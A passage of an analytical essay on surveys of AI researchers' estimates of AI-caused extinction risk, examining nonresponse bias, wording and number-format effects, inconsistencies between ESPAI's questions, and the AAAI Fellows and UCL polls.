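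Grace and colleagues report that response rates differed between the paid and unpaid groups, but not whether the answers did, which would have been much more informative. People who answer for free do so out of interest, curiosity or a sense of duty. The paid group should contain the same sort of people plus others who answered for the money, and the latter are probably more like the people who never answer.

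If payment puts nobody off, it is even possible to work out what the extra people think. Let r₀ and s₀ be the response rate and the worried share without payment, and r₁ and s₁ the same figures with payment. The worried share among those whom the money brought in is

(r₁ × s₁ − r₀ × s₀)/(r₁ − r₀).

In an invented example, 8% of authors answer without payment, and 66% of them are worried. With payment, 14% answer, and 58% of them are worried. Only 47% of those who answer only because they are paid would then be worried, and it would be a fair guess that most authors are not. If both groups were 58% worried, those who answer only because they are paid would also be 58% worried, and the case for a strong self-selection effect would look weak.

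The pilots were probably too small to settle this. At the invented response rates, they would yield about 80 and 140 answers, so the difference between the two shares would have a margin of error of 14 points. If the team had offered no payment to half of the 18,459 working addresses throughout the survey, the margin would have been about 4.5 points, small enough to detect the 8-point difference in the example. This would also have saved a good deal of money. It would have brought fewer answers and a lower response rate, but it would have been worthwhile because AI Impacts already has more answers than it needs for precision.

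However, paying respondents may not raise the response rate much. In a reply under Grace's *How bad a future do ML researchers expect* (2023), one of the pollsters wrote that $50 probably hadn't made much difference to the response rate in 2022 and so probably hadn't reduced any bias. When lilly suggested offering $100 to a random 4,000 people, Grace answered that she had tried $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". Lilly found this hard to believe and asked whether the drop was statistically significant. The FAQ now says AI Impacts could still pay some people much more than $50 and estimate the effect.

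Comparing early respondents with those who answered after reminders is an easier way to test for nonresponse bias. In 2022, reminders raised the response rate from 8–9% to about 17%, so roughly half of the respondents answered only after receiving at least one. If the people who answered at once were more worried than those who answered after the third or fourth email, the people who never answered are probably less worried still. Neither the paper on the 2023 wave nor the FAQ reports such a comparison, although survey software normally records when each answer comes in.

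## How wording and number format change a stated risk: the Forecasting Research Institute experiment

Some people who answer 5% in a survey may not believe the chance is one in twenty. The strongest reason to suspect this kind of measurement error in the risk figures comes from an experiment on members of the public, whose median estimate of extinction risk fell by a factor of more than half a million when researchers asked in a different way.

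### The public survey and its follow-up

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to collect and improve forecasts, ran the experiment alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of June to October 2022. The tournament brought together superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and experts on threats to humanity (FRI, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). Both groups estimated the chance that humanity would be extinct by 2100 and then tried to persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither group had persuaded the other much.

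Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, also wanted a comparison group of ordinary people. His team found them on Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, as he told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The 2023 tournament report by Karger and colleagues describes the group as 912 college graduates. The participants first gave their estimates as percentages.

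The team then went back to the same group with about ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million). This time people filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Group and answer format | Median chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 | Median chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
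|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, "1 in X" after seeing examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's two answers for the risk of extinction from AI, 2% and 1 in 30 million, differ by a factor of 600,000. With a world population of 8 billion, the first means 160 million expected deaths and the second about 270. An FRI employee commented under the announcement that the team hadn't spent much time on this kind of framing effect and that its size had surprised them.

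Public estimates vary between polls even when respondents answer in percentages. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes one of its earlier US polls, in which the most common estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about 1% and the median was about 15%, seven times FRI's median.

### Why the answers might have moved

The follow-up changed the answer format, added examples and came after respondents had answered once. Any of these could have changed their estimates. For instance, respondents could have taken a second request with a list of rare events as a hint that their first answers were too high. If that was the reason, people who saw only the second version would give higher estimates than people who saw both.

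If respondents anchor on the examples, a different list should produce different answers. Karger's team cut the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest number still on it. Karger thinks these people may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may be using the lowest number available to say that they think the risk is very low. In the second case, their answers show how they rank the risk, not how probable they think it is.

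The same could be true of percentages. Karger mentions an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave her probability that AI causes human extinction. She called herself an optimist and said "Not zero", then put it at maybe 15%.

Another explanation is that a request for a percentage makes people think of whole numbers from 0 to 100, so 1% feels like the smallest possible chance. If so, percentage answers should stay at 1% or above even when the list includes lightning at 0.0003%, and "1 in X" answers should stay tiny even when the list has no rare events. A commenter on FRI's announcement proposed a similar test, in which one group would see the rare events as percentages and another would see "1 in X" examples no rarer than dying in a car accident, at 1 in 100. Nobody in the discussion reported running it.

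Practised forecasters can avoid defaulting to whole numbers. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's forecasts, left out answers of zero and found that the 95th percentile was between 66,500 and 489,000 times the 5th in each of four categories. Some participants must therefore have entered very small numbers without a list to prompt them.

The "1 in X" format can also mislead people. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. A respondent who made this mistake would enter a larger X to express more worry. If many did, the people who gave the highest percentages would also tend to give the largest values of X. Anyone with the individual answers could check for this pattern.

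Rounding can't explain the gap, because someone who believed the chance was 1 in 30 million and rounded it to a whole percentage would type 0. Rounding would instead produce clusters of answers at 5, 10 and 50.

In *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that many people who say 50% mean that they have no idea. Mandel and Irwin (2023) call this the "fifty-fifty blip". In their experiment with 1,202 people, the blip was weaker when a statement of probability included a number than when it used only words. In *Measuring subjective probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) found that people answered exactly 50% less often on a visual scale from 0% to 100% than in an empty box.

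### Round numbers in ESPAI

Rounding and "no idea" answers matter more for ESPAI, whose risk medians have always been exactly 5% or 10%. If few people choose the numbers in between, the median stays at 5% until half the answers are 10% or more, and then it jumps to 10%.

This makes changes look bigger than they are, including the doubling of the headline median between 2023 and 2024. In 2023, at least 41% of respondents to each extinction question gave an answer of 10% or more, and in 2024, 51% did. An increase of at most ten percentage points in that share was enough to double the median.

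The "no idea" answers could move it just as easily. In 2023, 51.4% of the 661 people who answered the question about losing control of AI gave 10% or more, which is 340 people. Suppose that 20 of them typed 50 because they had no idea. Without them, the share would be

(340 − 20)/(661 − 20) = 49.9%,

and the median would drop below 10%. A "don't know" box would show how many such answers there are.

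### Neither format has a record of accuracy

FRI's experiment shows that the public's answers change with the question's wording and format, but it doesn't establish which answers are more accurate. It therefore doesn't show that the tiny numbers are what people really believe, as critics who cite it sometimes assume. Katja Grace of AI Impacts makes the same point, and a rough calculation supports her. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so it has about a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying out in any 78-year period. Humans are much more numerous and widespread than most mammals, so their risk from natural causes is surely lower. But the public's estimate of 1 in 15 million is more than a thousand times lower than the mammal figure, even though it also covers nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI.

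The percentages may instead be too high. In a post written with FRI about its next steps, Avital Morris explains that people usually ignore very unlikely events or treat them as impossible, but overestimate their likelihood when asked to think about them. A survey question about extinction asks respondents to think about such an event.

Researchers can test which format produces more accurate answers by asking about risks with known answers, such as Karger's examples of deaths from lightning, bee stings and falling fridges. His colleague Pavel Atanasov leads such an experiment. When Karger described it in 2024, a few hundred people had taken part, and some formats were producing more accurate answers than others. Knowing which format works best for these risks would be a step forward, but it might not be the best format for AI, since people can at least remember hearing of someone who died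 from a bee sting.

### Grace's reply

The AI Impacts FAQ addresses the concern that people who write 5% mean something like 0.0001%. Grace thinks this is unlikely to be a big problem and gives several reasons, some much stronger than others.

She argues that someone who means 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see how they would get to 5. That is a good answer to the idea that people are rounding, but it is less convincing if people use 5% to mean "unlikely". The median answer for extinction from any cause in FRI's public sample was 5% at first and 1 in 15 million later, so some people probably did switch from numbers like 5% to minuscule ones. The two medians can't show how many, because the half of the sample that gave the highest percentages need not overlap much with the half that later gave the lowest chances.

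She also asks what higher answers would mean if 5% means less than 1%. Does 10% mean less than 2%, and what does 50% mean? This supports the claim that many researchers see a serious risk. In 2023, 38% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on an "extremely bad" outcome, and it would take a very odd misunderstanding for all of them to have meant one in a million.

It supports the median less well. Another 20% of respondents gave at least 5% but less than 10%. If two in five of them meant something smaller than 5%, the true median would be below 5%. A field split between people who take the danger seriously and people who dismiss it would have many researchers who put the risk above 10% and few who put it around 5%, though Grace finds that pattern strange.

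Grace also relies on the similar or somewhat higher estimates from researchers who have thought more about the subject. If comparison with other rare events made people cut their estimates drastically, these researchers should already have encountered such comparisons and lowered theirs. But if they thought more about AI because they were worried, they may have started with higher estimates, which could hide a reduction. They could also have read about the social impacts of AI for years without ever comparing its risk with that of lightning.

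The tournament offers better support for her view. Its participants spent months forecasting several rare disasters, including nuclear war and pandemics. The AI experts' median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger cautions that news about AI safety may have contributed to these declines. Even after months of carefully comparing risks, the experts' median fell by only about half, far less than a 600,000-fold drop. However, these participants did not see the list of examples or use the "1 in X" format.

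Finally, Grace says that to her knowledge the effect has been observed only once, and among people with less quantitative training than her respondents. Both are fair points. When Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris in 2024, his team had not yet tried the second method on superforecasters or experts. The FRI employee expected a weaker effect in both groups, because superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities and most of the experts already had considered views. The reason given for the experts doesn't apply well to ESPAI respondents, only about a tenth of whom had given the subject "a great deal" of thought.

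Even a weaker effect could be large. If the new format lowered researchers' answers only tenfold, the median would fall from 5% to 0.5%. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a similar effect "might apply at some scale" to their respondents. AI Impacts could measure this effect by giving a few hundred randomly chosen respondents the "1 in X" format, half with examples and half without.

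### Three questions about extinction

ESPAI already varies the wording of its extinction question, though always in percentages. Each respondent gets one of three versions at random.

| What the question asks about | Wave | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
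| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances" causing it "within the next 100 years" | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The results for loss of control are in the wrong order. If humans lose control of advanced AI and it wipes them out, then AI advances have caused human extinction. AI advances could also do so in other ways, for example if a government used AI to design a weapon. So

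P(AI advances) = P(loss of control) + P(all other routes),

and since no probability is negative, the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Yet its median was twice as high in both waves. The narrower question is also the one behind the headline that Sundin and Melanie Mitchell criticised.

When AI Impacts published the 2022 results, it noted the problem and suggested two explanations. One was noise, since different people had answered the two questions. The other was the representativeness heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a picture they already have.

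Noise was a reasonable guess at the time. The means differed by 4.8 points in 2022, with a standard error of 2.7. In 2023 the gap was 3.2 points, but the larger samples cut the standard error to

√(23²/1321 + 26²/661) = 1.2.

A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred surveys, so the wording probably makes a difference, though a modest one. The means differ by about a fifth, although the medians of 5% and 10% make the difference look like a doubling.

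The other explanation has good precedents. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people for the chance of a flood in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people, and others for the chance of an earthquake in California that causes such a flood. The earthquake version got the higher estimates. A named cause makes a story easier to imagine, and "human inability to control" AI is a familiar story. (Support theory makes a similar prediction.)

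Respondents may also have read the question as conditional. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that humans lose control of advanced AI, and a 10% chance that this leads to extinction if it happens. The right answer is 5%. But a researcher who reads the question as "if we can't control AI, how likely is it to wipe us out?" will answer 10%, even though their beliefs are consistent. Pollsters could test this by asking separately how likely humans are to lose control.

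This weakens one of AI Impacts' arguments, which is that all three questions support an overall median of at least 5% because anyone who gives at least 5% to a narrower version of the risk must give at least 5% to the risk as a whole. That inference is valid for people whose answers follow the rule about parts and wholes, but the answers to the control question show that respondents as a group don't follow it. AI Impacts doesn't need the inference, though, because 1,321 people answered the broad question directly and their median was 5%.

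The mean for the 100-year version was lower than for the version without a time limit, as it should be, but the 1.8-point gap is small enough to be noise. Taken at face value, the gap implies that respondents expect nearly 90% of the risk to fall within the next century. Perhaps many of them paid little attention to the time limit.

### A fourth question with a different format

These answers are even less consistent with responses to the question about the long-run effects of HLMI, which nearly every respondent also got. That question asks people to divide 100% among five kinds of outcome, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The last category should include everything in the extinction questions and more. Respondents also have to assume that HLMI will exist, which should raise the risk if anything. But in 2023 the mean for that category was only 9%, compared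 with 16.2% for the broad extinction question.

Respondents could defend this if they thought much of the danger comes from weaker AI, before HLMI arrives, but the format is the more likely explanation. Someone who must also assign probability to four other outcomes, two of them good, has less left for the worst one than someone who fills in a single box.

This is the closest comparison to FRI's experiment within ESPAI's population. Changing the format moved the researchers' mean by a factor of 1.8 and left the median at 5%. That is somewhat reassuring for Grace, but both questions used percentages, so the result can't show how a "1 in X" format would affect answers.

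### Extinction or disempowerment

All three extinction questions also cover "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a headline that shortens this to "extinction" presents an upper limit on the probability of extinction as if it were an estimate. A researcher who answers 10% might put 9% on disempowerment and 1% on extinction, or the other way round, and the survey would record the same answer.

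AI Impacts chose the broader phrase to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. It has some evidence that literal extinction is the smaller part of researchers' concern. Several respondents mentioned other kinds of disaster in their written comments, and Grace has the impression that AI researchers tend to worry more about those.

The questions don't define disempowerment. Some respondents may imagine a few survivors living at the mercy of machines. Others may imagine a comfortable population that has handed every important decision to AI and can't take it back. Researchers could disagree about whether that second outcome is as bad as extinction or quite pleasant. Grace adds that "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does. A reader who sees only "extinction" might think of engineered viruses, when the respondents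 were thinking of a slow loss of political and economic power.

The phrase also makes it hard to compare ESPAI with the FRI tournament, where experts' median estimate for extinction alone by 2100 was 3%. ESPAI's 5% within 100 years covers a wider set of outcomes, so the two groups could have the same beliefs about extinction.

AI Impacts could estimate the two risks separately by asking one random group about extinction only, another about disempowerment without extinction, and a third about either. The first two averages should add up to the third. If their sum were much larger, asking about each outcome separately would be inflating the answers, and the separate estimates would be only a rough guide. Until it does this, an accurate headline for the 2023 result would say that the median AI researcher sees a 5% chance of human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment.

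## Polls that pointed the other way: the AAAI Fellows and the UCL survey

Two other polls of AI researchers led to headlines that the field doesn't see AI as a threat to human existence, but neither included a question about how likely extinction is.

### One question for the AAAI Fellows

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its Fellows, researchers it has honoured for sustained contributions to the field. The survey was sent on behalf of Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who objected to Bostrom's reliance on expert surveys in *Superintelligence*. The Fellows were given Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 Fellows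 responded, a rate of 41%.

| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September. He described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The article's headline was that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

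Nonresponse is a much smaller problem here than in ESPAI. Of the 80 Fellows who responded, 74 chose "more than 25 years" or "never". Nonresponse could account for that majority only if these Fellows were about twelve times as likely to answer as those who expected superintelligence sooner (74/6 = 12.3). For the majority behind ESPAI 2023's 5% median, the same ratio was only 1.37.

The weak point is that each Fellow could tick only one box. Someone who gave superintelligence a 30% chance within 25 years would tick "more than 25 years", and so would someone who gave it no chance before the year 3000. Suppose that all 54 Fellows who ticked that box put the chance within 25 years at 30%, the six who gave an earlier date put it at 60%, and the rest put it at zero. The average would be

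(54 × 30% + 6 × 60% + 20 × 0%) / 80 = 25%.

So Etzioni's results are compatible with the Fellows giving superintelligence a one in four chance of arriving by 2041, and few people would call that beyond the foreseeable horizon.

### Dafoe and Russell's reply

The headline also assumes that experts who don't expect superintelligent AI soon don't see it as a threat. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the survey didn't mention threats. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had taken part and ticked "more than 25 years" himself. Bostrom also thought the experts in his own poll had put too little probability on late dates. Etzioni's reasoning would imply that neither man believed superintelligent AI was a threat, though both did. Dafoe and Russell added that the same reasoning would dismiss climate change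 as a threat.

Dafoe and Russell contrasted Etzioni's poll with Müller and Bostrom's, which did ask about harm. More than half of the respondents among the 100 most-cited authors put at least a 15% chance on a bad or extremely bad outcome. But only 29 of the 100 replied, a lower response rate than Etzioni's, so "more than half" could be as few as 15 people. Dafoe and Russell also suggested that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. That headline would also overstate the data, because people who expect superintelligent AI don't necessarily think it is inevitable.

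Their main point still holds. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom directed. FHI reported that a more detailed comparison by Dafoe and his co-author found Etzioni's results similar to Müller and Bostrom's. That is plausible, because the most-cited authors Müller and Bostrom surveyed gave a median date of 2050 for an easier target than Etzioni's.

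Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that claims about AI risk need data and that his article had supplied some. The data in the article covered timelines rather than risk.

### Recruiting from arXiv

A team at University College London (UCL) ran a much bigger poll in June and July 2024, shortly before ESPAI's 2024 wave. The team first published the results in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method more fully.

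The UCL team collected 43,325 articles posted on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024 in its categories for AI, machine learning, computer vision and language processing. The articles had 165,226 authors. The team emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them, sent two reminders and offered no payment.

| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 100% |
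| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Finished it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Answered the open question about worries | 3,718 | 3.7% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started. AI Impacts puts it at 4% and compares that with ESPAI's 15%. But ESPAI's 15% includes anyone who answered at least one question, and its denominator leaves out addresses that didn't work. Comparing only people who finished gives 5.3% for UCL and 14% for ESPAI. ESPAI's rate is still much higher, as one would expect from a survey that paid participants $50.

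AI Impacts also complains that UCL excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues say they kept only completed surveys whose respondents had clicked "yes" on the consent form. It's odd that 1,058 people would finish a survey without clicking "yes", but a missing click probably has little to do with anyone's opinion of AI. AI Impacts' other complaint, that the team did not say how it chose the population, is much weaker now that the 2026 paper gives the categories and dates.

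The UCL survey's sampling frame is broader than ESPAI's. It includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, though 75% of respondents said their job mostly involves AI. Of those who named a country, only 8% worked in China and 11% in the UK. China almost certainly has more AI authors than the UK, so a British university probably got more replies at home. In ESPAI, respondents who had studied in Asia were more worried about extinction than other respondents, so a shortage of Chinese researchers could make the UCL survey understate the field's concern. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that some self-selection is likely.

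### "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

The survey's most quoted result comes from this question, which respondents answered in their own words. The team tried topic-modelling software, found it unhelpful and sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three categories to each answer. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk got 3.4%, or about 126 people.

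The paper's summary that only 3% of researchers "prioritise existential risks" describes this result fairly. But a public article by Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, is titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The survey can't support that stronger claim, because people can be concerned about something that isn't their greatest worry.

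The 3.4% also depends on how finely the team divided the answers. "Alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) are separate categories, although ESPAI's extinction questions explicitly include severe disempowerment. If no answer fell into more than one of these five categories, together they would cover

3.4 + 4.0 + 2.0 + 1.6 + 1.0 = 12.0%

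of respondents, more than malicious use. If the categories overlap completely, they cover only 4.0%. Not all of these people had extinction in mind, and one of the alignment answers is about using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it shares our interests. But the team did combine related categories elsewhere, reporting that nearly 25% of answers concerned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Karanam concedes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

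Hand-coding requires judgement even when the coder is careful. One answer in the misuse category calls AI a powerful tool that can be "misused in the wrong hands", which could just as well be coded as malicious use. Survey researchers usually have a second person code some of the answers independently and report how often the two agree. O'Donovan and colleagues discussed and refined their categories as a team but don't report an agreement rate.

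### What comes to mind and what people assent to

An open question lets respondents answer in their own words, while a closed question offers a fixed set of answers. The two often give very different results. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes an experiment in which Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans what they would most prefer in a job. Given five options, 59.1% chose important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment, and 17.2% chose chances for advancement. When people answered in their own words, the closest categories got 21.3% and 1.8%. Nearly 60% of the open answers didn't fit any of the five options.

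Schuman and Presser wrote a new list of answer choices based on the open answers, but the open and closed versions of the question still gave different results, so a poor list wasn't the whole explanation.

An open question measures what comes to mind, and a closed one measures what people choose or agree to once someone has raised it. The UCL survey also included a closed question about AI's negative effects. According to Tech Brew (2025), 77% of researchers picked misinformation and fake news from the list, and 65% picked the use of personal data without consent. In the open question, misinformation got 8.8% and privacy 4.0%, but these low figures don't show that most AI researchers are unconcerned about misinformation. Part of the gap arises because the open question asked for one thing and the list allowed several, but that limit applies equally to the 3.4% for existential risk in the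 open question.

Open mentions can't be converted into choices from the list. Researchers chose misinformation from the list about 9 times as often as they mentioned it in open answers, and they chose data use about 16 times as often as they mentioned privacy. Multiplying 3.4% by either number would not give a reliable estimate of how many researchers would have picked extinction.

The UCL result is therefore compatible with a median extinction risk of 5%. A researcher might think AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and is nearly certain to flood elections with fake videos. If asked for her greatest worry, she might well say fake videos. If every researcher thought and answered this way, the median would be 5% and nobody would mention extinction. The open-ended answers would look the same if everyone put the risk at zero, so they can't confirm the 5% either.

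Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, tested open-ended questions experimentally and found that, on balance, the answers reflect people's important concerns. So the UCL survey is decent evidence that extinction isn't one of the first things most researchers think of. ESPAI can't show this because its questions mention extinction. The UCL result is therefore useful to anyone who wants to know what researchers would like policymakers to work on now.

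But the wording of an open question also steers people. Schuman and Presser warn that it can constrain answers "in unintended ways" (quoted in Effortmark's *Book review*, 2011). Pollsters have long asked Americans for the most important problem facing the country "today", and few mention global warming. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, found more concern about it when they used a new version of the question. The phrase "most worries you" in the UCL question may still favour harms that people already see around them, even though the question isn't limited to today.

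### Dietterich's objection to assuming HLMI

Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take ESPAI 2023, objected that some of its questions require respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. He told Scientific American that not every AI researcher takes this for granted, and that almost any answer to such a question could support alarming conclusions.

The objection applies to the question about the long-run effects of HLMI. This is a conditional question, and it can be a useful one. Two researchers who disagree about whether HLMI is possible can still compare their views on how dangerous it would be, just as engineers can estimate the damage from a dam failure without agreeing on how likely the dam is to fail. But the answer isn't the overall chance of disaster. If B is an extremely bad outcome and H is the arrival of HLMI, then

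P(B) = P(B | H) × P(H) + P(B | not H) × P(not H).

The survey question measures only P(B | H), the probability of B if HLMI arrives. Someone who answers 10% but gives HLMI a 50% chance of ever arriving sees only a 5% chance that HLMI will arrive and B will follow. Someone who thinks HLMI is impossible has to answer about a situation they believe can't happen, so their answer is hard to interpret.

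How much this matters depends on how many researchers reject the premise. A quarter of Etzioni's respondents said that superintelligence would never arrive, and in the UCL survey 24% disagreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. Superintelligence is a higher bar than HLMI, and disagreeing that something is inevitable doesn't mean thinking it impossible, so a quarter is probably too high for HLMI. But suppose that a quarter of ESPAI's respondents did think it impossible, and that their answers were otherwise like everyone else's. Counting them as zero would lower the share who give at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome from 57.8% to

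0.75 × 57.8% = 43%,

and the median would drop below 5%.

Dietterich's objection doesn't apply to the better-known extinction figures, though. Respondents didn't have to assume HLMI in any of the three extinction questions, so those who thought AI would never reach that level could answer 0%. The medians were still 5% or 10%.

Dietterich also goes too far in saying that almost any result would support alarm. A median of 0% would have supported people who think the danger is imaginary. The conditional question offers good outcomes as well as bad ones, so it can produce an optimistic headline.

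### Extinction without a mechanism

Tim van Erven, who took the survey and regretted it, complained that the extinction questions don't specify how AI would kill everyone, what the AI could do or when. ESPAI's results don't distinguish respondents who have worked out a scenario from those whose idea of the risk comes from films. But naming a mechanism might push the estimates up, so it would be a poor remedy if van Erven's concern is that the survey exaggerates the risk. The question about losing control comes closest to naming one, and it got higher answers than the broader question.

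Asking for reasons afterwards would be better. Schuman and Presser recommend open "why" questions as follow-ups to important closed ones. ESPAI gives some open follow-ups to a random part of its sample. Comparing the answers to "how would this happen?" with the probabilities would show whether people with a definite scenario give higher probabilities than people without one.

Katja Grace replied in Scientific American that it's important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask, though not to the exclusion of everything else. The AI Impacts FAQ adds that policy always relies on guesses about the future. A government that rushes a technology or regulates it carefully is guessing how large its benefits and harms will be, and Grace thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated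 guesses of whoever makes the decision.

This is a reasonable defence of asking the question, but it doesn't show that the respondents have anything worth reporting. Kalton and Schuman describe an experiment in which 30% of people gave opinions on proposed laws that hardly any of them could have heard of. When the question offered a "no opinion" option, 10% or fewer did. In most of the experiments Kalton and Schuman review, adding this option didn't significantly change the balance of opinion among those who still answered. ESPAI could offer it too. Its median might not change much, but readers would learn how many researchers think they have a basis for an estimate. Dietterich would presumably welcome that, since he doubts that most respondents do a careful risk analysis and wants funders to pay for proper ones.

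### Who pays for the polls

Scientific American also reported objections to AI Impacts' funding, some of which has come from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both are connected to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the communications researcher, said that more and more people were having second thoughts about letting the movement set the agenda for AI.

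Grace responds that money for such work has been easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money also goes to respondents. She thinks it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing nonresponse bias and then feel obliged to introduce bias again. She has also written an essay setting out the arguments against expecting AI to wipe out humanity, and says her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think.

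These are decent answers to an accusation of rigging, but funders can influence a survey without anyone distorting the results. They choose which surveys to pay for, and those who worry about extinction are more likely to fund one with questions about it. Their choices affect which results exist, and so what journalists write about, even if every result is reported honestly. Easy access to funding may even be a sign of this influence.

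UK Research and Innovation, a public funder, paid for the UCL survey through its Responsible AI programme, as part of a project called Public Voices in AI. The questionnaire covers public participation, responsibility and training data, and the paper concludes that researchers and the public should talk more. A public funder has a less obvious stake in the extinction figure than effective altruists do, but its programme still influenced what the survey asked. Etzioni also had a possible stake in his poll's results, because he ran an AI research institute.

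A survey's funding is a reason to check its methods, but it doesn't show whether they are sound. A better test would be a poll that repeated ESPAI's wording and was run by people with no ties to effective altruism. The Cybernews poll of October 2026 is only a weak version of that test because its question was different and its recruitment is unclear.

### The same tests for all three polls

The worst-case bounds calculated earlier for ESPAI work for the other two polls as well.

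| | AAAI Fellows, 2016 | UCL, 2024 | ESPAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 92.5% expect superintelligence in more than 25 years or never | 3.4% name existential risk as their main worry | 57.8% give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance |
| Worst-case bounds | 38–97% | 0.1–96% | 9–94% |
| Asked for the chance of extinction | No | No | Yes |

Anyone who dismisses ESPAI for its response rate has to dismiss the UCL survey too. On more realistic assumptions, both the UCL survey and the AAAI Fellows poll hold up well. Even if researchers who worry most about existential risk were only a third as likely as everyone else to answer the UCL survey, their true share would be 9.5%. Few researchers volunteer extinction as their main worry, and in 2016 few AAAI Fellows expected superintelligence within 25 years. But it was a mistake to present either result as evidence of how dangerous researchers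 think AI is.

Critics have not held all surveys to the same standard. O'Donovan and colleagues say that ESPAI's framing undermines the value of its findings, and that some widely reported surveys of AI researchers have poor designs or small samples. Yet they call a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues more robust, although its response rate was 8%, about half of ESPAI's. They object that asking for probabilities hides researchers' uncertainty, but ESPAI publishes the spread of answers, which is enormous. Their own survey asked whether artificial general intelligence is inevitable but did not define the term, whereas ESPAI defines HLMI. They acknowledge that respondents will have understood the term differently.

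Critics who object to ESPAI's premises could make a similar complaint about the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which assumes that something does. Only 1.4% of those who answered said that nothing worried them, but 542 of the 4,260 people in the analysis left the answer blank. Some of them may have had no worries, and others may not have wanted to type an answer.

Margaret Mitchell criticised ESPAI for leaving out AI ethics conferences such as FAccT. The UCL survey's sampling frame partly shares this gap, because the team didn't search arXiv's separate category for computers and society. The survey could include ethics researchers only if they had papers listed in one of the four categories the team did search.

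AI Impacts has also been selective, comparing the highest figure for its own response rate with the lowest figure for UCL's. It could easily settle the larger disagreement by asking a random half of its next sample UCL's open question first, then asking everyone for the probability of extinction. The answers would show how many people who put that probability at 5% or 10% name something else as their greatest worry, and whether naming a worry first changes their estimate.

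## Mistaken invitations and missing laboratories: the 2024 survey

In December 2024, AI Impacts emailed invitations for ESPAI's 2024 wave to 19,874 addresses, aiming to reach people who had published at the six venues in 2023. Portfolio reports that 2,052 people answered, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts therefore removed 472 respondents, or 23%.

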